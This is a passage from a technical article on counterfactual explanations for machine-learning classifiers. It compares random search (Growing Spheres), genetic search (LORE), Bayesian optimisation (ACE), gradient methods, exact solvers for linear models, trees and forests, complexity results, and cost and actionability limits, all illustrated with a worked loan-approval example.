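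where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistical software. Solving $n\,P(\delta/r) = 1$ for $n$ = 10,000, the number that Laugel and colleagues used, gives the third column of the following table. These figures are a calculation for a single flat boundary and do not come from an experiment.

| Features | One random direction ($\sqrt{d}$) | One thin layer of 10,000 points | Many layers, each $\delta/1000$ thick |
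|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 58 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 784 | 28 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

All distances are multiples of the true distance $\delta$. The last column gives the distance at which the expected number of enemies, summed over all the layers searched so far, reaches one. The sum matters because Growing Spheres draws 10,000 new points in every layer. A single layer at 1.7 times the true distance is unlikely to produce an enemy, but hundreds of such layers together can.

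Thin layers require many points. To reach 1.8 times the true distance in steps of a thousandth, the search submits about 18 million points, or about 58 million with 784 features. Putting more points in each layer helps even less. Halving the figure of 7.6 for a single layer would take about 40 trillion points instead of 10,000.

The halving step can also fail, because it stops when it finds no enemies in the ball, even if the ball contains some. With 784 features and a ball six times too large, a sample of 10,000 evenly spread points would contain no enemies about 99 times in 100. The search would then start its layers far beyond the boundary it is meant to find.

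Real boundaries aren't single flat surfaces, which can help or hurt. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to smooth boundaries that curve very gently. For noise in a single random direction, a ball touching the boundary from either side must be able to have a radius at least $5d$ times the distance from $x$ to the boundary, which is 3,920 times with 784 features. They report that their estimates closely matched experiments on several deep neural networks, so the flat case is probably a fair guide for at least some of those networks.

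The table is a poorer guide for a random forest, whose boundary is made of many flat pieces, each perpendicular to a feature axis. If several pieces lie close to $x$ in different directions, a random search has several chances to hit one, so the table understates its chance of success. The table overstates that chance if the enemies near $x$ occupy a small pocket, which the search can easily miss.

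Fawzi and colleagues also considered searching for the best combination of $m$ random directions. This reduces the factor from $\sqrt{d}$ to about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so when $m$ is 1% of $d$, the change is only about ten times the smallest possible. Even a little guidance about which direction to move in can therefore help more than many extra random points.

### What Growing Spheres found in practice

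Laugel and colleagues tried the method on 39,644 articles from the news website Mashable, each described by 58 numerical features such as the number of words in the title. They trained a random forest to predict whether readers would share an article more than 1,400 times. The forest was only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random popular article above a random unpopular one, so guessing would give 0.5.)

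The forest classified one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", as unpopular. Growing Spheres found two changes that would reverse the prediction: 2,016 more shares for the least-shared Mashable article linked in the piece, and an increase of 913 in a measure of how widely readers shared the top articles with the same keywords. Across the 11,893 test articles, 80% of the explanations changed 9 features or fewer, and none changed more than 17.

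The 2018 version of the experiment used the same data and settings, but 80% of the explanations changed 10 features or fewer, and the maximum was 20. Laugel and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It may come from a newly trained forest, the corrected layers or chance, since the random search can give a different answer each time. Either way, a difference of one or two features doesn't mean much.

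The second experiment in 2017 used a support vector machine trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. It separated the two digits well, with an AUC of 0.98. For each of the 3,528 test images, Growing Spheres found an image classified as the other digit that differed in at most 62 pixels, or 7.9% of the image. The altered images shown in the paper did not look like proper examples of the other digit.

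Laugel and colleagues rightly take these low counts as a sign that the method produces readable explanations. But the counts also imply that the first stage overshot. A random point changes all 784 pixels, so the second stage must have reset at least 722 of them every time. In a typical random direction, the 722 smallest changes make up about 62% of the squared distance. The inequality above allows that much resetting only if the first stage ended at least 1.6 times as far away as the nearest enemy. This is again a calculated minimum, and the true overshoot could be much larger.

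In the thesis, Laugel examined the connection directly by running Growing Spheres on the Boston Housing data, which have 13 features, with $n$ ranging from 10 to 100,000. He recorded how many features the second stage could reset and how much distance this saved. Larger samples tended to leave fewer features to reset, as Proposition 1 would suggest, and the distance saved also shrank. Both effects levelled off at about 10,000 points, while the running time kept rising.

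Laugel concludes that some of the remaining error is hard to remove by drawing more points. The flat-boundary calculation gives a likely reason. With 13 features, a single layer should produce its first enemy at about 2.7 times the true distance if $n$ is 10 and 1.2 times if $n$ is 10,000. Raising $n$ to 100,000 would reduce this only to 1.12. For the other experiments on this dataset, Laugel used only 2,000 points to keep the running time reasonable. On data with hundreds of features, even 10,000 points would leave a much larger error.

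### Breeding a neighbourhood: LORE

Growing Spheres doesn't use the points it rejects to choose where to search next. If the bank approves applicants with higher savings, each new layer still contains as many points with lower savings as before. A genetic algorithm uses earlier results to guide its search. It scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, combines their features and makes random changes, then scores the new generation. Mannino and Koushik had already used a genetic algorithm for inverse classification in 2000.

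*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach in a method called LORE. LORE evolves two equal-sized groups of candidates around $x$, one classified the same as $x$ and one classified differently. Over ten generations, it combines candidates with probability 0.5 and alters them with probability 0.2. Candidates score better if they are close to $x$. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the distance as combining a count of mismatched categories with a normalised Euclidean distance on the numerical features, so LORE can handle inputs with both categorical and numerical features.

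LORE trains a decision tree on both groups to imitate the model in this neighbourhood, rather than simply returning the nearest enemy in the population. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, until the input reaches a leaf that gives a class. The path that $x$ follows becomes a rule that explains the decision. The paths to leaves of the other class become counterfactual rules, and LORE picks those with the fewest conditions that $x$ fails to meet.

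Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a 22-year-old who has no job or car and asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal is that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule requires the applicant to be over 25 and ask for 5,000 or less, and the other requires a job as a clerk and a car. Each has two conditions that the applicant doesn't meet.

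A rule is more informative than a single point because it covers a range of inputs. It also shows at a glance that there is more than one way to get the loan. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) summarises the method and compares a neighbourhood filled by uniform random sampling with one filled by genetic sampling. Equal numbers of allies and enemies give the tree examples on both sides of the boundary, whereas a random sample near $x$ might contain hardly any enemies.

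The drawback is that the rules describe the tree, which may classify an input differently from the model. Suppose LORE explained the refusal of our applicant at (1, 1). A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the bank's sloping boundary with steps, so it might produce the rule "savings above 2.2: approve". But an applicant with income 1 and savings 2.21 scores 11.84, and the bank would refuse them. Anyone who uses such a rule should pick an input that satisfies it and test that input on the model.

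LORE also counts unmet conditions without measuring how far each one is from being met, so it prefers a rule that requires one very large change to a rule that requires two small ones. Laugel objects in the thesis that, within the neighbourhood, LORE accepts a more distant answer to get a simpler one. The neighbourhood limits that distance, but its size depends on where the genetic algorithm placed its points.

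Guidotti and colleagues call LORE parameter-free, meaning that users don't have to choose the number of features or the precision of the explanation. It still needs a value for the number of neighbours, and the settings of the genetic algorithm are fixed in advance. LORE also requires the range of each feature. Growing Spheres doesn't in principle, but in practice it needs the ranges to put the features on a common scale.

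### Making each query count: ACE

LORE and Growing Spheres both assume that predictions are free. If a bank uses another company's model and pays for each prediction, or the company limits the number of requests, a search that submits 10,000 points per layer is impractical. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a method designed for this situation. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding the best value of a function with few evaluations.

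ACE assumes that the yes-or-no decision comes from a smooth score $f(x)$, and that the model changes its answer where $f(x)$ crosses 0.5. This score is hidden, so ACE estimates it from the classes observed so far, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess at every point and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. The uncertainty is small near points already classified and large in unexplored areas.

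ACE then looks for a low value of

$$J(x') = \|x' - x\| + \lambda\,|f(x') - 0.5| + \Theta(x')$$

The first part rewards staying close to $x$ and the second rewards being on the boundary. $\Theta$ adds a penalty for changing many features and rules out points that look unlike the data. $\lambda$ starts at 10 and grows at every step, so being on the boundary carries more weight as the search goes on.

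To choose the next point to submit, ACE calculates each candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would lower the best $J$ so far, counting zero when it would not. Suppose the best value so far is 2. A candidate that will almost certainly give 1.7 has an expected improvement of 0.3. Another is equally likely to give 1 or 4, so its expected improvement is half of 1, or 0.5. ACE submits the second candidate, which also gives the Gaussian process more information about an area where its predictions are uncertain.

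After each answer, ACE updates its estimate and chooses again. When the candidates stop moving, it checks 8,000 evenly spread points against the estimate, which requires no queries. It takes the point closest to $x$ among those that seem to lie on the boundary. It repeats the procedure as long as each round finds a closer point.

For the loan applicant, a few queries might show that the bank refuses (1.4, 1.2) and approves (2, 2.5). ACE would then estimate a boundary somewhere between these points and make its next queries there, while Growing Spheres would still be drawing points with lower savings than the applicant has.

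ACE needs far fewer queries than Growing Spheres. Guerrero and Rojas explained the predictions of a random forest on eight datasets. For one patient in a diabetes dataset with eight features, ACE used 71 queries on average over 100 runs, and Growing Spheres used 28,013.

It is less clear that ACE's answers are as good. For the same patient, its enemies were 34.1 away on average, compared with 5.5 for those from Growing Spheres. On KC2, a software-fault dataset, the distances were 627 and 28. Guerrero and Rojas describe the distances from Growing Spheres as "slightly better", which understates differences of about sixfold for the patient and more than twentyfold on KC2.

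These distances are in raw units, however, so a single feature with large numbers can dominate them. ACE instead minimises a cost function that divides each change by the feature's standard deviation. When Guerrero and Rojas measured distance that way, over 100 different cases per dataset, ACE came closer than Growing Spheres on three of the four datasets with only numerical features. On the fourth, about blood donors, it was nearly three times further away. The saving in queries is well supported, but the ranking by distance depends on the units.

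ACE also needs more than predictions. It starts with 30 classified points, or 15 for the dataset with four features. They come from the training data or from a distribution whose mean, spread and limits the user must know. These points count towards the totals above, but someone without data who doesn't know what typical applicants look like can't generate them sensibly.

The smoothness assumption could also cause trouble. A random forest's output moves in steps, and an estimate based on 70 points can easily smooth over a small pocket of enemies close to $x$. Growing Spheres doesn't assume smoothness, and it is likely to find the pocket when there are only a few features and the model can be queried freely. With hundreds of features, neither method is guaranteed to come close to the nearest enemy, and access to the model's slopes becomes much more useful.

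## Searching with access to the model

Anyone with access to the model can calculate which way to change the input instead of trying directions at random. For a linear model, one line of algebra on the weights gives the exact nearest input that is classified differently. A neural network's gradient gives a good starting direction but doesn't guarantee where the search will end. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so an exact search has to work through their structure, which can take very long for a large forest.

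### A formula for linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and approves if the total $w \cdot x$ reaches a threshold $b$. The gap is the number of points the applicant lacks, $b - w \cdot x$. A change $d$ adds $w \cdot d$ points, so the task is to find the shortest $d$ for which $w \cdot d$ equals the gap. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how many points a change of a given length can add:

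$$\text{gap} = w \cdot d \le \|w\|\,\|d\|$$

Any change shorter than gap/‖w‖ is therefore too short. A change of exactly that length is enough only if it points in the same direction as $w$, so $d = t\,w$ for some number $t$. Then $t\,\|w\|^2$ must equal the gap, and the nearest enemy is

$$e^* = x + \frac{\text{gap}}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For the loan applicant, $w$ is (3, 4), $\|w\|^2$ is 25 and the gap is 5. The step is 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which moves the applicant to (1.6, 1.8), a distance of 5/5 = 1.

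The formula needs only small changes for other cases. If the cost is $\sum_i a_i d_i^2$, with a weight $a_i$ on each feature, the change in feature $i$ becomes proportional to $w_i / a_i$. Giving savings four times the weight of income changes the applicant's step to (1.15, 0.38). The formula applies directly to logistic regression, because a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the linear score. If there are several classes, each with its own linear score, one can calculate the step to every other class and keep the shortest.

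### Following the slope of a neural network

A neural network's boundary can bend, so no such formula exists. But its score has a slope at almost every point, the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. Wachter and colleagues use the gradient to solve

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + c(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the score of the candidate $x'$, $y'$ is the target score and $c$ is the cost function. Taken literally, the maximum over $\lambda$ makes the penalty infinite unless the candidate hits the target exactly. In practice, they minimise the sum for one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, and minimise again until the score is close enough to the target. This resembles training, except that training adjusts the weights and this search adjusts the input. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to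 train the network seemed to work equally well.

The loan example shows what raising $\lambda$ does. With a target of 12 and squared straight-line distance as the cost, the minimum is at

$$x' = x + \frac{5\lambda}{1 + 25\lambda}\,(3, 4)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.04, this gives (1.3, 1.4), which scores 9.5. The score rises to 11.81 when $\lambda$ is 1 and to 11.998 when it is 100. The score stays below 12 however large $\lambda$ gets, so the bank refuses all these applications. Setting the target slightly above the threshold fixes the problem. With a target of 12.1 and $\lambda$ at 10, the search ends at a score of 12.08.

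Starting with a very large $\lambda$ would not save time. The distance would have little effect, so a search that began at a random point would move quickly to the nearest part of the boundary and then slowly along it. In the loan example with $\lambda$ at 100, the function curves about 2,500 times as sharply across the boundary as along it, so steps small enough to be stable across the boundary make almost no progress along it.

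Wachter and colleagues' diabetes network takes eight features, and their search kept each one within the range seen in the data. Two of the three women they show needed only a different insulin level. The third needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three explanations reach a risk of 0.51, although the target was 0.5. A finite $\lambda$ or a loose stopping rule would cause this kind of miss. It would matter only if a doctor treated 0.5 as a cut-off, because 0.51 could be on the wrong side.

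Their law-school network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, but it behaves almost like a linear model. The five students' counterfactuals under the weighted l1 cost, all with race set to white, lie within 0.2 exam points of the line

$$2.6 \times \text{grades} + \text{exam score} = 42.1$$

The closed form can therefore predict what their search should return with unweighted l2 distance. For the student with grades of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the closed form gives 8.3 and 20.5, and the search returned 8.4 and 20.6. This example is a weak test of the search, because a nearly straight boundary creates few local minima where the search could get stuck.

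### Where the slope fails

On a curved surface, a search that takes only small improving steps can end in a local minimum, a point better than every nearby point but not the best overall. Suppose that, as savings rise from 1, a network's score climbs to 11 at savings of 2, falls to 9 at savings of 3, and passes 12 only at savings of 4. A search that starts at 1 will settle near 2, because every small step from there lowers the score. Raising $\lambda$ only moves the result closer to 2.

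Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other end points can serve as the alternative explanations they recommend giving. More starts improve the odds of finding the nearest enemy, but we can't tell from the results whether the search has missed a nearer one.

Flat regions cause a different problem. Many networks turn a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which barely changes when $s$ is far from zero. At $s = -10$ its slope is about 0.000045. If the target probability is 0.5, distance is measured in l1 and one unit of a feature adds one to $s$, then $\lambda$ must exceed about 22,000 before a small change to that feature improves the objective. A search that uses $s$ instead of the probability avoids this. But a random forest's output is constant between its thresholds, so its slope there is zero and no value of $\lambda$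 helps.

### Writing a decision tree as equations

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small decision tree. The tree approves anyone with income above 1.5. For everyone else it checks savings, and approves if they are above 2.2. This gives three leaves:

| Leaf | Income | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 1.5 | at most 2.2 | refuse |
| B | at most 1.5 | above 2.2 | approve |
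| C | above 1.5 | any | approve |

Each leaf is a box in the feature space, so the nearest enemy is easy to find. The applicant at (1, 1) can reach leaf B by raising savings by just over 1.2, or the nearer leaf C by raising income by just over 0.5.

A forest has too many combinations of leaves to list like this, but one can describe it in equations and give them to a solver. Mixed-integer programming minimises a cost subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For the bank's tree, let $i$ and $s$ be the new income and savings, each between 0 and 5, and let $z_A$, $z_B$ and $z_C$ be 1 for the leaf the applicant lands in and 0 for the others. With l1 distance, and 0.01 as the smallest step past a threshold, the whole problem is

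$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & p + q \\
\text{one leaf:} \quad & z_A + z_B + z_C = 1 \\
\text{income split:} \quad & i \le 1.5 + 3.5\,z_C, \quad i \ge 1.51\,z_C \\
\text{savings split:} \quad & s \le 2.2 + 2.8\,(1 - z_A), \quad s \ge 2.21\,z_B \\
\text{approval:} \quad & z_B + z_C = 1 \\
\text{sizes of changes:} \quad & p \ge i - 1,\;\; p \ge 1 - i,\;\; q \ge s - 1,\;\; q \ge 1 - s
\end{aligned}$$

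If $z_C$ is 0, the first income constraint caps income at 1.5. If $z_C$ is 1, the cap rises to 5, which is no restriction, and the second constraint requires an income of at least 1.51.

A solver typically begins by letting the $z$ variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Here it could set $z_B$ to 0.4 and $z_C$ to 0.6 and leave the applicant at (1, 1), with a cost of 0. An applicant can't be partly in a leaf, so this isn't a valid solution, but it establishes that the true cost is at least 0. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. The lowest cost is 0.51 with $z_C$ at 1, and 1.21 with $z_C$ at 0. It discards the second case and returns (1.51, 1), having proved that no point with a lower cost satisfies the constraints. This method, called branch and bound, can discard whole groups of cases without examining each one. It works best when the fractional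 version gives a bound close to the true cost, but here the bound was 0 and the true cost was 0.51.

Satisfiability solvers offer another route. They take a logical formula and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use one in a method called MACE. For the bank's tree, the formula is

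$$\big[(i > 1.5) \lor (i \le 1.5 \land s > 2.2)\big] \;\land\; |i - 1| + |s - 1| \le \delta$$

The solver can only decide whether an enemy exists within a given distance $\delta$, so MACE repeatedly halves the range that could contain the distance to the nearest enemy. For example, starting from a range of 0 to 2, it might find an enemy within 1, prove there is none within 0.5, and then find one within 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. After these five queries, the nearest enemy is known to be between 0.5 and 0.5625 away.

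"Model-agnostic" here means that the method works for many kinds of model. It still requires the model's complete description, so someone with only black-box access can't use it.

The same encodings work for neural networks built from ReLUs, neurons that pass on their input $u$ if it is positive and otherwise output 0. For a satisfiability solver, the output $h$ satisfies "either $h = u$ and $u \ge 0$, or $h = 0$ and $u < 0$". In a mixed-integer program, one variable $a$, equal to 0 or 1, records which case applies:

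$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge u, \quad h \le M a, \quad h \le u + M(1 - a)$$

where $M$ is a number larger than $u$ can ever be in size. Each ReLU can double the number of cases. Karimi and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, which already allow up to about a million combinations.

### Solvers for forests

In a forest, each tree has its own leaf variables, but all the trees share the same feature values. The solver can't choose the best leaf in each tree separately, because one leaf might require income above 3 and another income below 2. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, though most of these combinations include leaves that contradict each other.

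Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, describe a mixed-integer program that Cui and colleagues wrote for this search in 2015, with a yes-or-no variable for every leaf and every interval between thresholds. Parmentier and Vidal's own method, OCEAN, uses one yes-or-no variable per level of each tree to record whether the input goes left or right, so a tree with five levels of splits needs 5 instead of 32. Continuous variables track the path, but the constraints force them to be 0 or 1. For a forest trained on the Adult census data, with trees up to 8 levels deep, the older program had 3.2 million non-zero terms and OCEAN's had 128,000.

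The comparison used forests of 100 trees, each up to 5 levels deep, and 20 inputs from each of eight datasets. "Feature tweaking", a 2017 heuristic by Tolomei and colleagues, looks for changes to the input that would alter the votes of individual trees.

| Dataset | Features | Feature tweaking: distance ÷ optimum | Feature tweaking (s) | MACE (s) | Cui and colleagues (s) | OCEAN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
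| Adult | 11 | 15.9 | 3.0 | 20.6 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
| Credit card | 14 | 10.2 | 29.4 | 41.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 4.5 | 22.7 | 15.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| German credit | 9 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 19.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Online news | 47 | 31.7 | 10.1 | >900 | >900 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 30 | 1.4 | 11.0 | >900 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spambase | 57 | none found | – | >900 | >900 | 2.7 |
| Students | 30 | none found | – | >900 | 69.6 | 1.1 |

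Finding an exact answer was therefore practical on every dataset, including the Mashable articles that Laugel and colleagues had searched with Growing Spheres ("Online news" in the table). The distances in the third column are evidence against feature tweaking in particular. The comparison did not include Growing Spheres, and a better heuristic than feature tweaking might have come much closer to the exact answer.

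MACE's distances averaged 1.1 times the optimum on Adult and 1.2 times on the credit data. MACE guarantees only that its result lies within a chosen tolerance of the optimum, here 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many enemies are probably closer to the input than that. Karimi and colleagues' own results support this explanation. For a random forest on the credit data, MACE's enemies were on average 61% closer than the nearest differently classified case in the dataset, and 97% closer when the tolerance was tightened to 0.00001. The halving needs only about seven more queries to reach the tighter tolerance.

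*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the search further. Changing an income without crossing a threshold doesn't change a forest's prediction if nothing else changes, so the paper's method, CPCF, only chooses an interval for each feature. In the bank's tree, income and savings have two intervals each. The distance to the upper interval is 0.5 for income and 1.2 for savings. CPCF uses constraint programming, in which the solver repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of any solution.

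On ten datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble, CPCF performed best overall. A method based on maximum satisfiability, which enforces some conditions and penalizes breaking others, did particularly well when each tree cast one whole vote. OCEAN remained competitive when trees contributed probabilities and features had a moderate number of thresholds, especially if the user could build the program once and reuse it for many inputs.

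### Which models are hard to search

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No known method does this in every case for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard in general, but a particular search written as a mixed-integer program may be easy, as with the bank's tree, which needed only two subtractions.

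Any single decision tree is easy to search in the same way. For each leaf of the wanted class, the search moves every feature the shortest distance into the leaf's range. It then keeps the result closest to the original input. The running time grows with the number of leaves times the number of features.

Linear models with continuous features are also easy to search. The closed form handles l2 distance. With l1 distance, the search changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit of distance, moving to the next one if the first reaches its limit. To change as few features as possible, it takes them in order of the most points each could add. But even with a linear model, the search can be hard if the features are yes-or-no and changing each one adds a different amount to the distance. Finding the set of changes that adds enough points with the smallest total distance is then a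 version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Searching a forest for an input it approves is NP-hard, because a forest can encode 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether yes-or-no features can be set to satisfy $m$ conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three features to have a stated value. The forest has one small tree per condition, which votes to approve if the condition holds and to refuse otherwise, and $m - 1$ trees that always vote to refuse. A majority of the $2m - 1$ trees approves only if every condition holds, so any approved input solves the 3-SAT problem.

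This makes it NP-hard to find an enemy at any distance, let alone the nearest. Knowing one enemy doesn't help in general. One could add a switch that, when flipped, satisfies all $m$ condition trees but moves the input a long way. Flipping it would always produce an enemy, but checking whether a nearer one exists would still require solving the puzzle.

With ReLU networks, the search is NP-hard for the same reason. Each condition gets one neuron that outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't, and the network approves only if the outputs add up to 0. The construction also works for continuous features between 0 and 1 if each feature gets two extra neurons that penalise fractional values.

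These results describe the worst case as models grow. If the number of features is small and fixed, searching even a large forest takes polynomial time, because its thresholds divide the space into a manageable number of boxes. Two features with 100 thresholds each give 10,201 boxes to check. With 57 features there are far too many boxes to check one by one, yet OCEAN solved such cases in about three seconds, so the forests people train in practice can be much easier to search than the worst ones.

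### What a proof of optimality adds

Suppose a heuristic finds leaf B of the bank's tree and returns the advice to raise savings by 1.21. The advice is valid, but without further searching nobody would know that raising income by 0.51 was enough. An exact solver returns the smaller change, along with a proof that, to within the tolerance, the bank would refuse the applicant after any change smaller than that. A finite number of black-box predictions can't prove this without further assumptions, because the bank might approve some untested point in the region around the applicant.

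Proof also matters when an organisation explains decisions to many people. Khouna and colleagues point out that a heuristic's errors can be uneven, so some people get nearly minimal advice while others get far more burdensome advice than they need. Two applicants in the same position could get different explanations only because the search started from different random points.

Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal explanations should gradually become a requirement for transparency, because the mathematical definition fully determines them. This overstates the case a little, since several differently classified inputs can tie for nearest, and the choice between them may change which features the explanation mentions. The proof of optimality also holds only for the chosen cost function and the solver's version of the model. Rounding can make that version disagree with the original model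 near a threshold, so it is still worth checking the final answer on the original.

An exact solver can be useful even if it runs out of time. If the nearest enemy it has found is 0.60 away and it has proved that none is closer than 0.55, the explanation is at most about 9% further away than necessary.

### Guaranteeing the other class for many inputs

Even an optimal enemy is a single point, so the explanation doesn't show what happens if the applicant's other details change meanwhile. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes explanations that cover a set of inputs. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation lists features to change, with their new values, and features to keep as they are. The model is then certain to return the other class, whatever values the remaining features take.

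They illustrate this with a model that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. The input has only feature 1 on, so the model returns 0. One explanation is to turn feature 2 on and keep feature 1 on, whatever the value of feature 3. Another is to turn feature 3 on, whatever the values of the other two.

Under the bank's original formula, raising savings to 2.25 earns approval only if the applicant's income doesn't fall, so this explanation has to keep income at 1. Raising savings to 3 is a larger change, 2 instead of 1.25, but it gives 12 points from savings alone, so the bank would approve at any income.

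The method finds an explanation in two passes. The first begins with every feature free to change. For each feature in turn, a solver checks whether an enemy would still exist if that feature returned to its original value. If so, the feature keeps that value from then on. Growing Spheres also resets features one at a time, but it tests a single point, whereas the solver covers every possible value of the features that remain free.

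The second pass begins with the enemy just found. It checks the unchanged features one at a time and releases each one if the solver proves that the class stays the same whatever value that feature takes. It doesn't need to test the changed features, because if one of them could take any value, it could take its original value, and the first pass would already have restored it. Each feature needs at most two solver calls, though a single call can be slow for a large model.

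Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees trained with XGBoost and neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 ReLUs. They compared it with Growing Spheres, with an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method, and with DiCE, a popular tool designed to produce several diverse counterfactuals.

| Method | Trees: enemies found | Trees: features changed | Trees: seconds | Networks: enemies found | Networks: features changed | Networks: seconds |
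|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive explanation | 3,755 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.6 | 41.1 | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

The numbers of features changed and the times are averages. The guarantee evidently did not require changing more features than the other methods changed to produce a single point. The last row is only weak evidence against Wachter and colleagues' method, which minimises the size of the changes, not their number. Still, l1 distance usually favours few changes, and these datasets have only 27 features on average. Changing 20 of them suggests that this implementation often ended its search far from the nearest enemy.

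The table counts the features that changed but does not report how far each one moved. Conjunctive explanations do not use a distance measure, so nothing keeps the changes small. An optional step picks an enemy further from the boundary to widen the guarantee, which may well make the changes larger.

The method also does not guarantee the fewest possible changes, only that no feature can be removed from the list it returns. For the networks trained on one genetics dataset with 58 features, it changed 6.1 features on average, compared with 4.2 for DiCE.

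The guarantees were broad for trees, where 58% of features were free to take any value. This is partly because some trained ensembles ignore many of their features. On the same genetics data, the tree ensemble used only one feature, so the other 57 were necessarily free. Among the features that the ensembles did use, 49% were free. For the networks, 17% of all features were free, and 22% of the explanations covered only a single point. Choosing enemies further from the boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of single-point explanations to 12%.

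One can also take a point found by another method and compute which of its feature values are enough to guarantee the new class. If these leave out a feature that the explanation recommended changing, at least one of the recommended changes was unnecessary. This happened with 23% of DiCE's points for trees and 9% for networks.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every enemy that changes the smallest possible number of features, which is closer to the philosophical idea of considering all the nearest possible worlds. For the tree ensembles, 428 of the 3,755 searches reached the five-minute time limit. Among those that finished, the median list had 19 entries and the longest had 17,697.

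## Restricting the search to changes that can be made

The closest input that would be approved can be useless as advice, even if an exact solver has proved that no closer one exists. The smallest change that gets the loan raises income by 0.6 and savings by 0.8, but the applicant may be unable to save more, and their job may have a pay ceiling. If savings have to stay at 1 and income can't go above 2, the highest score they can reach is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The bank requires 12, so no change this applicant can make would get the loan.

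Whether an answer exists therefore depends on how the search is limited. Lash and colleagues worked out a detailed way to set these limits in two 2016 papers.

### Three kinds of feature

Lash and colleagues sort the features into three groups. Unchangeable features, such as a patient's age, keep their values. Directly changeable features, such as diet, are those a person can act on. Indirectly changeable features, such as blood glucose, change in response to the others, but a person can't set them directly. Each directly changeable feature has a lower and an upper bound, a cost for raising it and a separate cost for lowering it. The total cost cannot exceed a budget $B$.

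Write $U$, $D$ and $I$ for the three groups and $\bar{x}$ for the original input. The search is then

$$\min_{x_D} \; f\big(\bar{x}_U,\, H(x_D, \bar{x}_U),\, x_D\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x_D - \bar{x}_D) \le B, \quad l_i \le x_i \le u_i$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of the bad outcome and $\phi$ is the total cost. $H$ estimates the indirect features from the other two groups. In the experiments it averages the values of past cases and gives more weight to those that most resemble the new one.

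The earlier paper applies a fixed penalty per unit of change. The later one, on generalized inverse classification, multiplies the penalty by the square of the change. As with l1 and l2 distance, the linear penalty favours changing few features and the squared one favours changing several a little. With a linear penalty of 1 per unit and a budget of 0.8, the loan applicant would use the whole budget to increase savings and reach a score of 10.2.

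The bounds can also record which direction of change an expert considers beneficial for each feature. Hard-line bounds, as Lash and colleagues call them, let a feature move only in that direction. Elastic bounds also let it move the other way, without penalty, if the model then predicts a better outcome. On heart-disease data, elastic bounds gave one of their methods a clearly larger drop in predicted risk, but Lash and colleagues warn that the resulting advice might contradict a cardiologist's recommendations. Elastic bounds can also let the search exploit noise in the model through changes that hard-line bounds would block.

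### The cheapest approval or the best score for the money

A least-cost search fixes the outcome and minimises the cost. Lash's search fixes the cost and improves the outcome as far as it can. If both features have a squared cost with price 1, the best score the loan applicant can buy with a budget $B$ is

$$7 + 5\sqrt{B}$$

A budget of 0.64 is the same limit as the straight-line distance of 0.8 in the first section, so the applicant again stops at a score of 11 and the bank refuses. A budget of 1 gives a score of exactly 12, which is enough for approval. With a budget of 4, the search goes on to (2.2, 2.6), which scores 17, even though 12 would have been enough.

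Using the whole budget makes sense for a heart patient, because lower risk is better at any level. It makes less sense for a loan applicant, who only needs to reach the approval threshold. In that case, the user can run software built for budgets repeatedly to find the smallest budget that changes the decision.

### Keeping candidates within the limits

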